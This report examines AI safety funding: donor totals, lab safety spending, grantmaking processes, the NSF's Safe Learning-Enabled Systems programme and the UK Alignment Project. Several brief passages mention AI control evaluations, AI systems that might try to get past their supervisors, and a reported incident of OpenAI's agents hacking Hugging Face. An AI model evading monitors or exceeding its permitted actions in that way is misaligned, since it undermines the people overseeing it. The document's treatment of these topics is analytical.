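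The funders' own figures for 2024 come to much less. Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $41 million. Longview directed less than half as much as in 2025, so perhaps $30 million. If the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $6 million and the Tactical Opportunities Fund about $10 million, the total was about $255 million. Climate philanthropy would then have been 35 to 60 times as large.

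Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each total includes. "AI safety and security" may cover policy grants that the $168 million leaves out, along with gifts from donors whom Manifund does not list. Outsiders can't check this because Open Philanthropy did not itemise its AI total in the essay.

The climate figure is uncertain too. *Funding trends 2024*, a ClimateWorks Foundation report (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024), estimates that foundations and individuals together gave between $9.3 billion and $15.8 billion. Much of the uncertainty comes from individual giving, which is hard to estimate. Foundations alone gave at least $4.8 billion, nearly three times as much as in 2019. That figure is a better match for Manifund's table, which lists foundations and funds but few individuals, and it is about 19 times the $255 million. A multiple of 20 is therefore defensible, though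 for a narrower comparison than the one Open Philanthropy made.

It is also out of date. The same $4.8 billion is between eight and nine times the AI safety money listed for 2025, and less than three times the amount expected for 2026. These later multiples are rough, because climate giving has probably changed since 2023 as well. None of them shows how much AI safety ought to receive, because that depends on what more money would achieve in each field.

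### What AI companies spend on safety

McAleese made the most transparent estimate of safety spending inside AI companies. He guessed the size of each company's safety team, multiplied it by a typical salary, and doubled the result to cover offices, benefits, computing and other costs. He based the doubling on the tax returns of MIRI and Redwood Research, whose total spending was 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages. For example, he estimated that Anthropic's team had 10 to 40 people costing about $600,000 each. His total for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller company called Conjecture was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

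McAleese's total is now far too old to use, since his figures counted only 164 employees at Anthropic. His method also leaves out most of the cost of large experiments, as he acknowledged when he called the estimate conservative. It is also unclear what counts as safety work. McAleese credited OpenAI with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, but companies also routinely use the technique to make commercial chatbots.

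A newer, rough estimate by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson is that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight (*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, 2026). If that means 300 people, they would cost $180 million a year at McAleese's figure of $600,000 each. But pay may be much higher now. Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote in March 2026 that people in safety jobs at the big companies could earn millions of dollars a year. At $2 million each, 300 people would cost $600 million a year, slightly more than all the donors in the table gave in 2025.

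Computing could add even more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going on the final training runs of released models. If 1% of the $5 billion went on safety, that would be $50 million, more than McAleese's total for all four companies. The companies' published accounts are little help in working out the actual share. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at three AI companies, Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, has categories for computing, staff and other costs, but none for safety.

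Lennart Finke used publications as a guide to effort in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* He collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had an AI model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling clearly at Anthropic.

Finke noted that a blog post and a paper can take very different amounts of work. Commenters pointed out that he had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which could account for some of Anthropic's decline. They also said that companies rarely publish the research that improves their best models. If so, safety would make up a larger share of the companies' publications than of their spending.

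## How do the donors choose, and what does relying on them cost?

According to *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026), only 30 to 60 people in the world choose AI safety grants. If Manifund's total of about $1.85 billion for 2026 is right, they will direct an average of $31 million to $62 million each. Some run open competitions with published rules, while others can approve a grant alone within days.

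### An open call for proposals

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited researchers to apply for grants in technical AI safety. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. According to its *Request for Proposals* (2025), applicants first sent a 300-word summary, which staff aimed to answer within two weeks. Staff then asked promising applicants for a research plan, a timeline and a budget. These documents and a short video call would probably be enough for a small grant, but for a larger one staff also wanted to discuss their main doubts with the applicant. They aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal.

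Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. They could pay for access to commercial AI models, a new professor's laboratory or a new research organisation.

Staff listed 21 research areas and starred the eight they were most eager to fund. One of the eight was control evaluations, which test whether safeguards still work when AI systems try to get around them. Staff set a high bar for three other areas, including new ideas for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They advised applicants who had a choice to avoid those three.

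### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks a panel of "recommenders" to put numbers on each application, and software helps turn the numbers into grants. The fund calls this the S-process, short for simulation process. Twelve recommenders took part in the round described in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and Tallinn supplied all the money.

For each applicant, a recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. The fund calls this estimate a marginal utility function, and it usually falls as funding grows.

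Suppose a recommender has $500,000 to allocate between two charities. She thinks the first dollar to charity X is worth ten points, and that the value falls by two points with every $100,000. For charity Y the first dollar is worth six points, and the value falls by one point with every $100,000. She should fund X alone until its next dollar is worth only six points, and then split the rest so that the two charities stay level. If x and y are the amounts in hundreds of thousands of dollars, the solution satisfies

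10 − 2x = 6 − y and x + y = 5.

X gets $300,000 and Y gets $200,000, and the next dollar to either would be worth four points.

Tallinn similarly enters how much he values letting each recommender direct more of his money, and the software simulates many ways of dividing it among them. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their numbers as the round goes on. Tallinn can adjust the results at the end.

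If a second recommender also has $500,000 and gives it all to charity Z, Z gets that money even though the first recommender gave it no points. A committee that ranked applicants by their average score might have rejected Z. The fund designed its process to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about.

In 2024 the fund also divided the panel into tracks, with six recommenders on a main track and three each on tracks for freedom and fairness. It added a simulated recommender whose numbers were the average of everyone's. MIRI received $54,000, all through the freedom track, and a research group at Brown University received $326,000, all through the fairness track.

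Some applicants also receive an advance, called a speculation grant, before the panel has finished. If the panel then recommends less, they keep the larger sum. A laboratory at the Australian National University was promised $480,000 this way, and the panel later recommended only $32,000. Across the round, these differences added $850,000 to the $19 million the process recommended.

### Regranting at Manifund

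Manifund gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who each choose grants alone. The FTX Future Fund pioneered the method, according to Manifund. The typical grant is between $5,000 and $50,000, and Manifund (2025) says it can pay within a week of a regrantor's recommendation.

In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues for using them because one person can know only so many researchers. A part-time regrantor's first $100,000 may therefore do more good than a full-time grantmaker's last $100,000, because the regrantor starts with the best few projects he knows.

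Regrantors can also offer money to people who haven't asked for it. In October 2023 Joel Becker heard that Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, was unsure whether to ask for support. Becker gave him $7,200 so he could spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million.

### The $160 million for Resolution

Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's alignment research group, began in June 2026 and announced its grant from Coefficient Giving in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The grant is Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety so far, and slightly more than it gave to all technical safety work in 2025.

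The base grant is $108 million of the total. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. A small part of the base is for Resolution to pass on to other researchers.

Resolution described its plans in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. It wants AI systems to help produce mathematical theory about alignment, and it will also run experiments. The grant will pay for the computing this work needs, but not for training large models. Salaries will be well above what universities and nonprofits offer, but Resolution won't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now, and Resolution hopes to add others once it has results.

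### Speed and peer review

Coefficient Giving confirmed its grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. It took only 12 days from the first conversation to approve a smaller grant of $10 million for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, which will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. AISI took longer, opening its Alignment Project in July 2025 and naming its first 60 winners in February 2026.

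Private donors decide faster than public agencies largely because fewer people have to agree. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Public agencies usually ask several outside experts to judge full proposals against published criteria, and many send the comments to the applicants. Applicants rejected by private grantmakers have complained that they got no scores and only vague reasons.

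Private grantmaking is not always more secretive than academic peer review, though, where reviewers are usually anonymous. Manifund (2025) publishes its regrantors' reasons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets recommenders publish their own numbers, although half of the 2024 panel chose to stay anonymous.

Coefficient Giving says it is hurrying because AI could transform the world within the next few years. If so, waiting seven months for a decision wastes valuable time. But light review is much easier to justify for Manifund's $7,200 grant than for Resolution's $160 million, because a small mistake loses little money and other funders can correct it. Making a third of Resolution's money conditional limits the loss somewhat, but the conditions concern hiring and computing, so they test whether the organisation is growing rather than whether its research is any good.

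### Early bets that public bodies took up

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, argues that donors can build expertise before governments are ready to act. His example in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) is Redwood Research, a lab that works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems and that he says would not exist without philanthropic money. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to analyse the incident.

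Public bodies have taken up some of this work. Coefficient Giving pointed out in October 2025 that AISI now does the kind of research Redwood pioneered. Coefficient Giving also paid for Cybench, a test of hacking ability by Percy Liang at Stanford University, which evaluators now use on new models before release. In July 2023 Manifund's regrantors gave Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, $25,000 for six months of research into how models work internally. He now leads AISI's model transparency work.

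These are good examples, but the funders chose them, so they are weak evidence of how often such grants fail or whether a public agency would have backed the same people a year later. Manifund replies that its giving depends on a few big successes, each of which can make up for many failures. Its main example is Timaeus, a research group that received $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023 and later merged with Resolution. Manifund estimates that those grants would now be worth $7.6 million if they had been investments, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting in total.

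That calculation values a grant by how much money Coefficient Giving later paid, so it measures whether one funder agreed with another, not what Timaeus discovered. The funders also didn't judge independently. According to Manifund, public comments from two of the regrantors probably helped Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended $343,000 for it in 2024.

### Shared blind spots

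When a few people make most of the decisions, their mistakes are hard for anyone else to correct. Coefficient Giving admits this, and said in the same October 2025 essay that it had been slow to act on its view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable, but was now catching up. It said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making its own technical grants in the meantime.

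Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, gave two reasons for the delay. The organisation had too few grantmakers with technical knowledge and struggled to hire more, and it had found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. The staff shortage was the funder's own failing, but a lack of projects would have limited any funder, public or private. Technical grants then more than tripled in 2025, which suggests that the staff shortage mattered more, though the new money may also have led to projects that would not otherwise have existed.

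Coefficient Giving's answer is to bring in more donors. It says it can usually offer them AI safety grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. Coefficient Giving has reason to estimate high, since it is looking for donors. But if the estimate is even roughly right, some of the best grants are not being made because they don't suit the couple who fund Good Ventures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers a partial remedy, since its process lets a single enthusiast overrule the rest of the panel. But Moskovitz is paying for a large part of its 2026 round, so the fund is not financially independent of him.

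### Reliance on personal networks

Grantmakers short of time tend to look for projects among people they already know. FAR.AI uses $12 million from Open Philanthropy to fund academics and independent researchers, and considers only people nominated by experts with strong track records. It explained in *Grantmaking* that it lacks the staff to evaluate more people, though it plans to hold open calls. Manifund values regrantors partly for their contacts, and says many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies.

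Donors may never consider a good researcher who knows none of these people. But a colleague who has worked with someone for years knows things that a short form can't convey, and Long's case suggests that contacts can help someone who would not have applied. Open Philanthropy also tried to reach strangers with its 2025 call, which told researchers who had barely thought about the topics to apply anyway. Public peer review also relies on insiders, since established academics do much of the reviewing.

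A better test would be to count the grants that go to people with no previous connection to the funder. Without that number, it's hard to tell whether open calls change who gets funded or mainly attract people already in the funder's network.

### Research that follows the funders' tastes

Open Philanthropy admitted in its 2025 call that its list of areas was biased towards subjects its evaluators knew, and it did not claim that these were the most important ones. Researchers who need money have good reason to adapt to such a list, and the stars and warnings showed which areas Open Philanthropy preferred.

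Public agencies also choose topics, but a physicist who dislikes one agency's priorities can often apply to another, while an alignment researcher outside the companies has had one dominant funder. The funder can also influence a project after choosing it. Coefficient Giving says it often encourages grantees to consider larger budgets, including more computing and higher salaries.

The funder's defence is that its priorities would change, and they seem to have. In 2025 it set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. A year later it made its largest AI safety grant to Resolution, which plans to work on alignment theory and explicitly wants to align superintelligence. Resolution's approach may not have counted as entirely new, so this may not be a complete reversal. Still, a researcher who dropped an ambitious theoretical project in 2025 because of the high bar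 might have had a better chance of funding a year later.

### Political distrust

The source of the money matters more in policy work than in technical research. A mathematical proof about an AI system is valid whoever paid for it, but the influence of a think tank's advice on regulation depends more on whether politicians trust it. They may reasonably ask who funds the think tank.

Coefficient Giving argues that conservative groups benefit from recognisably conservative donors, and groups working on European policy from European ones. It looks for other donors because Good Ventures may not suit some conservative groups that could do useful work on AI policy. Many of its grantees also don't want any one source to provide most of their income. If a group limits Good Ventures to half of its budget, each dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give one more.

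Coefficient Giving's links to effective altruism have also made it a target for people in the AI industry who think safety fears are exaggerated, according to Smith. Berger told Smith that the label "has a lot of baggage at this point", although he still supports the movement's goal.

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, made a more general objection in a July 2026 debate with Berger in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. He argues that large-scale philanthropy turns private wealth into public influence, so it is a form of power that the public should scrutinise. Donors get tax breaks for using this power and face little accountability. Reich thinks philanthropy is legitimate when it pays for long-term experiments and then asks democratic governments to adopt the ones that work.

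Berger sees a large gift as an extension of small personal giving. He thinks people have a right to act on their own idea of the good without first persuading a majority. He adds that governments neglect people who cannot vote, such as foreigners who would benefit from a malaria vaccine. Reich replies that a right to express one's values doesn't explain why the public should subsidise that expression.

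Some alignment grants pass Reich's test, since AISI adopted Redwood's line of research after donors had paid for the early work. The test is harder for grants to advocates who try to influence the government directly, because the government is then judging proposals from groups that exist to persuade it. The same donors often fund both, so the distinction is not always clear.

### Ties to AI companies

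Some of the biggest donors have also invested in the companies whose products the research is meant to make safe. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Tallinn had earlier backed DeepMind, which Google later bought. In 2025 Moskovitz reportedly moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle so that he would not profit from them. Good Ventures' policy of giving AI shares to a malaria charity by default has a similar purpose.

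Giving the shares away removes the private gain, but part of the conflict of interest may remain. A charity that holds them has more to spend when Anthropic does well, so its staff may find it harder to support someone who wants to slow Anthropic down. Selling the shares soon after the transfer would reduce this problem.

Tallinn's record suggests that investors can support critics of the industry. The recommendations in his 2024 round included $288,000 for the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety rules, as well as the money for MIRI. He also favours speed limits on AI development, which could reduce the value of his investments.

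Personal ties are harder to give up than shares. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and lacks the personal stakes that others have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic's seven founders have all promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated that each owns about 1.8% of the company. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, the promises would be worth about $5.4 billion each and $37.8 billion together at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. That is more than five times the $7 billion that Smith says Coefficient Giving and its predecessors have given away since 2011. The founders don't have to give the money to AI safety, and the amount will depend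 on the share price when they sell.

Money from Anthropic's staff could also weaken outside checks on the company. Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy requires certain independent reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer with no shares in Anthropic could then still depend on gifts from employees who hold them.

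Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group because the grantmaker serves Anthropic's interests. A rejection alone cannot prove this, since a funder could have other doubts about a protest group. But Transformer, a Coefficient Giving grantee, also considers PauseAI and MIRI unlikely to receive much of the money from Anthropic's shares. A donor who works at an AI company could honestly prefer safety research that helps the company over a campaign to stop it.

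The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict of interest because it holds a large stake in OpenAI. Reich said in July that the foundation had promised to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, across all its causes. He worried that it could meet the promise by paying into a donor-advised fund, an account that lets a donor claim the tax benefit now and choose the charities later, with no deadline. Berger doubted that it would.

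### What would a fall in AI valuations do?

Much of this new wealth is still hard to spend. As of 3 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still planning to list on the stock market, and Smith expected both to do so later in the year. Current and former Anthropic employees have had one chance to sell up to $6 billion of shares privately.

Berger's projection of about $40 billion a year in new US giving assumes that both listings succeed. Shares and other assets worth perhaps $400 billion would go to philanthropy, and the donors would spend 10% of them a year. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe, whose essay popularised the projection, estimated the assets at $370 billion. Forbes gave a figure of about $300 billion over several years, according to Fortune (2026). Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so another $40 billion would increase that by about 6.5%.

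The spending rate matters as much as the share price. Reich notes that the wealthy have usually given away only 1% to 1.5% a year, and private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets. The table applies these rates to Berger's figure, then to half and a fifth of it.

| Value of the assets | 10% spent a year | 5% spent a year | 1.5% spent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion | $6 billion |
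| $200 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | $3 billion |
| $80 billion | $8 billion | $4 billion | $1.2 billion |

These sums cover all causes. Nobody knows what share AI safety will get, but 5% would be $60 million a year in the least generous case and $2 billion in the most generous, which is slightly more than Manifund's estimate for the whole field in 2026. About half of the assets belong to the OpenAI Foundation, and Berger expects donors to rely on established advisers like his own organisation for well under half of the money.

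A crash would affect existing money less. Moskovitz's Facebook fortune is less exposed, although Facebook's parent company, Meta, now spends so heavily on AI that its shares might fall too. Any grants from Anthropic's staff would also be safer than those of the FTX Future Fund. Jeff Kaufman, who works at a biosecurity nonprofit, pointed out that a bankruptcy court would not reclaim gifts from honestly earned shares just because the company later lost value.

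Organisations that are growing now face the greater danger. Coefficient Giving says it is funding a larger field partly to prepare for a possible wave of new donors. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, and Redwood is expanding too. If the listings fail, Coefficient Giving would have to support these larger organisations for longer or let some of them shrink. It could not support them indefinitely, because Transformer's figures imply that Moskovitz is worth about $10 billion, and Coefficient Giving expects to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes.

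Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies it examines. Whether that is dangerous depends on why the value falls. If investors sell because AI has stopped improving, alignment research may become less urgent too. But competition could force the companies to lower their prices and wipe out their profits while their models kept getting more capable. Donors would then have less money for alignment research as it became more necessary.

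## What did the NSF's joint programme with Open Philanthropy do?

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds academic research, ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), a $20 million competition for American researchers working on AI safety. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF, which would pass the money on to the projects it chose. Private organisations usually do this kind of regranting.

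A learning-enabled system is any system with a part trained on data, such as a car that uses a model to recognise pedestrians. Chatbots also qualify, but few of the projects were about them.

### The money

*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, the call for proposals that NSF published in February 2023, set two deadlines, 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024. NSF expected to spend $10 million on about nine awards in each round. Up to five would be "Foundation" projects, worth up to $800,000 over three years, and up to four would be "Synergy" projects, worth up to $1.5 million over four years. Five Foundation and four Synergy awards at their maximum sizes would cost exactly $10 million.

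If the NSF's $20 million budget for the programme included Open Philanthropy's $5 million, the gift covered a quarter of it. If the gift was additional, it covered a fifth of the total. The gift supported the whole programme, so comparing it with the first round alone, which gives 46%, is misleading. The NSF barred applicants from volunteering to share the costs, so universities could not improve their chances by offering their own money.

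The programme was small by the donor's standards. Both rounds together had a smaller budget than its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017.

### What applicants had to show

The NSF wanted researchers to give precise safety guarantees, backed by evidence. Developers usually test a model on a fixed set of examples, which gives little assurance about other situations. Checking every possible input may be impossible, so the NSF let researchers generate test data that represented realistic but fairly pessimistic conditions and show that their system stayed safe under them.

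Suppose a team is building a warehouse robot that navigates with a trained camera system. The team might promise that the robot will come within half a metre of a person on no more than one trip in 100,000. Under the NSF's rules, the team would have to explain in plain English why this promise matters and list the assumptions behind it, such as good lighting and people walking at normal speed. It would also need a method, at least partly automated, to measure how well the robot stays within this limit, and a plan to check the results by simulation and prototyping. The NSF would return a Synergy proposal without review if it did not include experiments on an actual system.

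The NSF would not fund projects that made a system safer only as a side effect of making it more accurate. It also excluded research on defending systems against attackers.

Only American universities and nonprofit research organisations could apply. A researcher working alone, whom the Long-Term Future Fund might have supported, was therefore ineligible.

### The donors' role

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had no vote on the awards. The NSF ran the peer review, and it usually sends each proposal to three to ten outside experts. A programme officer weighs their advice and makes a recommendation, which senior staff review. The NSF then sends applicants the full text of the reviews without the reviewers' names.

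The donors could observe the review process and read the proposals, the anonymous reviews and the summaries of panel discussions. The NSF also promised to share the grantees' annual and final reports with them. The donors' employees could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

Open Philanthropy had a much weaker role in the joint programme than in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, when its staff read the applications and then decided how much money to add. It could still read the proposals, which might have helped it find academics to fund directly, but there is no evidence that it used them this way.

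The donors probably had more influence over the programme's subject. The NSF said the programme built on goals it shared with them. Its examples of unsafe behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", a common worry among alignment researchers, and it asked for methods of inspecting the internal logic of trained models. The NSF's staff might have included these topics anyway.

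### The first round

On 31 October 2023, five months after the deadline, NSF (2023) announced $10.9 million for eleven projects, which was two projects and about $900,000 more than it had planned for the round. Sethuraman Panchanathan, the agency's director, said "we consider safety paramount to the responsible expansion and evolution of AI".

The table sorts the projects by subject, using the summaries that the NSF published with the announcement. Some projects could fit more than one row, such as the University of Virginia's, which uses reinforcement learning to test self-driving car software.

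| Subject | Projects | Lead universities |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems | 5 | Princeton; Illinois with South Carolina; Virginia; Nebraska with Augusta; Pennsylvania with Berkeley |
| Power systems | 1 | Virginia Tech with Berkeley |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | Michigan with Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania |
| Detecting unfamiliar data | 1 | Wisconsin |
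| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard; UCLA with Illinois |

Eight of the eleven are about physical systems or reinforcement learning, and only two are about generative AI, which produces text or images.

The Virginia team looks for rare but realistic traffic situations that make driving software fail, then improves the software so it doesn't fail that way again. Princeton researchers are building a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes when the robot is about to do something unsafe.

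The Nebraska and Augusta project is closest to the NSF's idea of a guarantee. Its researchers are developing a formal language for describing what an autonomous system should do over time, including how uncertain its learned parts are. Software would check the system against this description and return a yes or no, or a number showing how safe it is. According to the abstract on FindGrants, a commercial site that lists grants, the team will test the tools on small self-driving cars.

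The NSF's rules help to explain why there was so little on generative AI. Safety is fairly easy to define for a car, which should not hit anything. A chatbot's safety depends on who is asking and why, so it is hard to write the kind of precise guarantee the NSF wanted. Applicants also had little time to adapt, because the NSF published the call about three months after ChatGPT's release and closed the first round three months later.

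### The second round

The NSF made further awards in 2024. If it kept to its $20 million budget, it had about $9.1 million left for them. At least one funded research on large language models, the type of model behind chatbots. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reported that Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at the University of Illinois received $800,000 for this work.

Existing safety measures often rely on people to label a model's answers, which is slow, and the labellers can disagree. Zhao and Zhang want to calculate safety scores automatically from the model's output. One part of the project tests whether the model detects when a question is unlike anything it was trained on. Another tests whether it gives consistent answers in similar contexts. A third, called "Alignment Safety", aims to keep answers in line with what the user wants, and especially to avoid false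 or misleading ones. The team can retrain open models to make unsafe answers less likely, but can only change the prompts for closed commercial models.

A second grant went to a more typical subject. *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* (Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis, 2025) describes a plan to monitor learning systems for unsafe behaviour and let them keep learning safely while in use. According to its abstract on CPS-VO, the work draws mainly on control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, and on formal methods, which use logic to prove that a system behaves as specified.

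### How much of this is alignment research?

Whether SLES projects count as alignment research depends on how much weight to give the last part of the definition, which extends it to systems more capable than people. Without that part, nearly every SLES project would count, since a car that avoids pedestrians is doing what its developers intended.

Few projects clearly bear on more capable systems. The Harvard team seeks mathematical assurances that generative AI will not stray from its intended behaviour in both the near and long term. The UCLA and Illinois team wants to assess the safety of AI programs that generate sequences, and the NSF's summary mentions aligning AI with human values. The rules capped each grant at $1.5 million, so the two projects account for at most $3 million, or 28%, of the first round's $10.9 million.

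Three others are borderline. The Wisconsin project tries to detect data unlike anything a system saw in training, which matters because a model that passed its tests may misbehave in situations they didn't cover. The two reinforcement learning projects add safety limits to the training method behind the tampering problem that helped persuade Karnofsky to fund the field. Including these three would bring the count to five of the eleven projects.

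Princeton's supervisor also resembles Redwood Research's work on AI control, since both put a safeguard around a system that nobody fully trusts. But a faulty home robot makes mistakes without trying to get past its supervisor, whereas the AI systems Redwood worries about might try to get past theirs.

It is also unclear whether the guarantees could work for more capable systems. The NSF's grantees discussed this with other researchers at a 2025 workshop, described in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). Formal verification tools can prove, for example, that a small change to an image won't change a model's output, and researchers have also applied these tools to networks designed to stop unmanned aircraft from colliding. But strong guarantees are hard to obtain for large language models in practice, because the tools don't work well on large models and often can't handle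 properties that depend on meaning, which nobody has a formula for.

Statistical guarantees are easier to obtain, but they can miss rare events and may fail when conditions change. That is a serious weakness for alignment, where the main fear is a rare, disastrous failure under new conditions. SLES was mostly research on the reliability of machines that operate in the physical world. The work was useful, but only a minority of it was alignment research in the full sense.

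### What followed

SLES ended on schedule. The NSF had set the programme to run for fiscal years 2023 and 2024, and the trade outlet Potomac Officers Club described the January 2024 deadline as the "second and final" one. The programme's web page, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, is now marked "archived" and names no successor.

The workshop took place at the University of Pennsylvania on 26 February 2025 and doubled as a meeting of the SLES grantees. One aim was to broaden the scope of SLES, according to the announcement from Penn Engineering's ASSET Center, *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*. Most of the grantees had a background in control theory, formal methods or the engineering of systems that combine software with physical machinery, so the organisers also invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models.

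The participants set out a wider research agenda than the NSF had funded. One of their four working groups dealt with attacks on AI systems, which the call for proposals had excluded. The group recommended more work on AI agents that use outside tools, groups of interacting agents, and systems that reason at length before answering. Another group agreed that what "safe" means depends on the setting. For example, a robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care.

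The workshop report also argues that AI safety is a particularly good subject for academics with government grants, because it is hard to turn into revenue and so is less of a priority for the AI industry. This is the public-good argument for funding, though academics who hope for such grants have an interest in making it. The report recommends a research programme focused on AI safety, which would bring the different fields together.

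The existing projects still had time to run. The grant held by Kyriakos Vamvoudakis at Georgia Tech lasts until September 2027. It is not clear whether the NSF has cut any SLES grants since 2025. FindGrants, a commercial site, lists the Nebraska and Augusta project with an end date of July 2027, under an award number that seems to date from 2026. The project's abstract still credits the partnership with Open Philanthropy, which suggests that this grant has survived, but the listing is weak evidence and covers only this project.

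### Did private money start something lasting?

Open Philanthropy's gift helped to create a public grant competition on AI safety at a time when governments were paying for very little of this work. The NSF put in about three dollars for every dollar from Open Philanthropy. It is hard to know how much of that public money was new to the subject, because control theorists and robotics researchers could already apply to other NSF programmes, and some of these projects might have won grants there.

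The competition did not last, probably in large part because of its design. The donor made a fixed gift to a programme with a fixed end, and the call for proposals contained no commitment to continue, so the NSF could let the programme expire without anyone having to decide to close it.

Some effects of SLES may outlast the programme. Zhao and Zhang planned to apply to the NSF for more money when their grant ended, and to start a graduate course on trustworthy AI in autumn 2025. If the NSF funds such researchers through its ordinary programmes, SLES will have helped to build a field even though it had no direct successor. It is too early to judge this, because several projects are due to finish in 2027 or later.

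A donor who wanted a permanent programme could instead have offered, for example, to pay half the cost in the first year and a smaller share each year after, on condition that the agency made up the difference. The agency would then have had to decide early whether it valued the research enough to pay for all of it.

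## How have later joint schemes divided the bill?

Governments, donors and companies have shared the cost of alignment research in several ways since the NSF's SLES programme. Britain's Alignment Project has sixteen backers, including companies whose models are the subject of the research. Canada and Germany have taken on most of the cost of LawZero, a nonprofit that private donors started. Two American agencies are planning a forum for university research. In Britain, Nvidia has promised computing power instead of cash.

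### Who pays for the Alignment Project

AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported a fund of over £15 million and listed nine partners. Four were public or mainly publicly funded: the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British agency that funds risky research. The other five were Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

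In February 2026 AISI announced another £12 million and six more partners: OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. The £27 million total is about two-fifths of AISI's annual budget, which Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight* puts at about £66 million.

The announcements give amounts for only three contributions.

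| Backer | Type of payer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) |
| AWS | Company | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | Government | C$1 million (about £550,000) |
| The other twelve backers | Mixed | Not stated separately |

OpenAI's gift is 21% of the £27 million, so governments supplied at most 79%. If the total also includes all of Amazon's credits, the governments' maximum share falls to 61%. Contributions from Microsoft, Anthropic and the charities lower it further by unknown amounts. Canada is the only government whose contribution has a published figure, about 2% of the total.

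The £27 million is therefore not all British public spending, even though the figure appears in British government press releases. In a written answer to Parliament, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, accurately described the project as a funding consortium "distributing up to £27m" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer OpenAI's grant, so it may be listed as a backer for that work and not for money of its own. The Government of Canada (2025) said its AI Safety Institute would pay Canada's C$1 million contribution through CIFAR, which then made the Canadian awards.

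### One application, several payers

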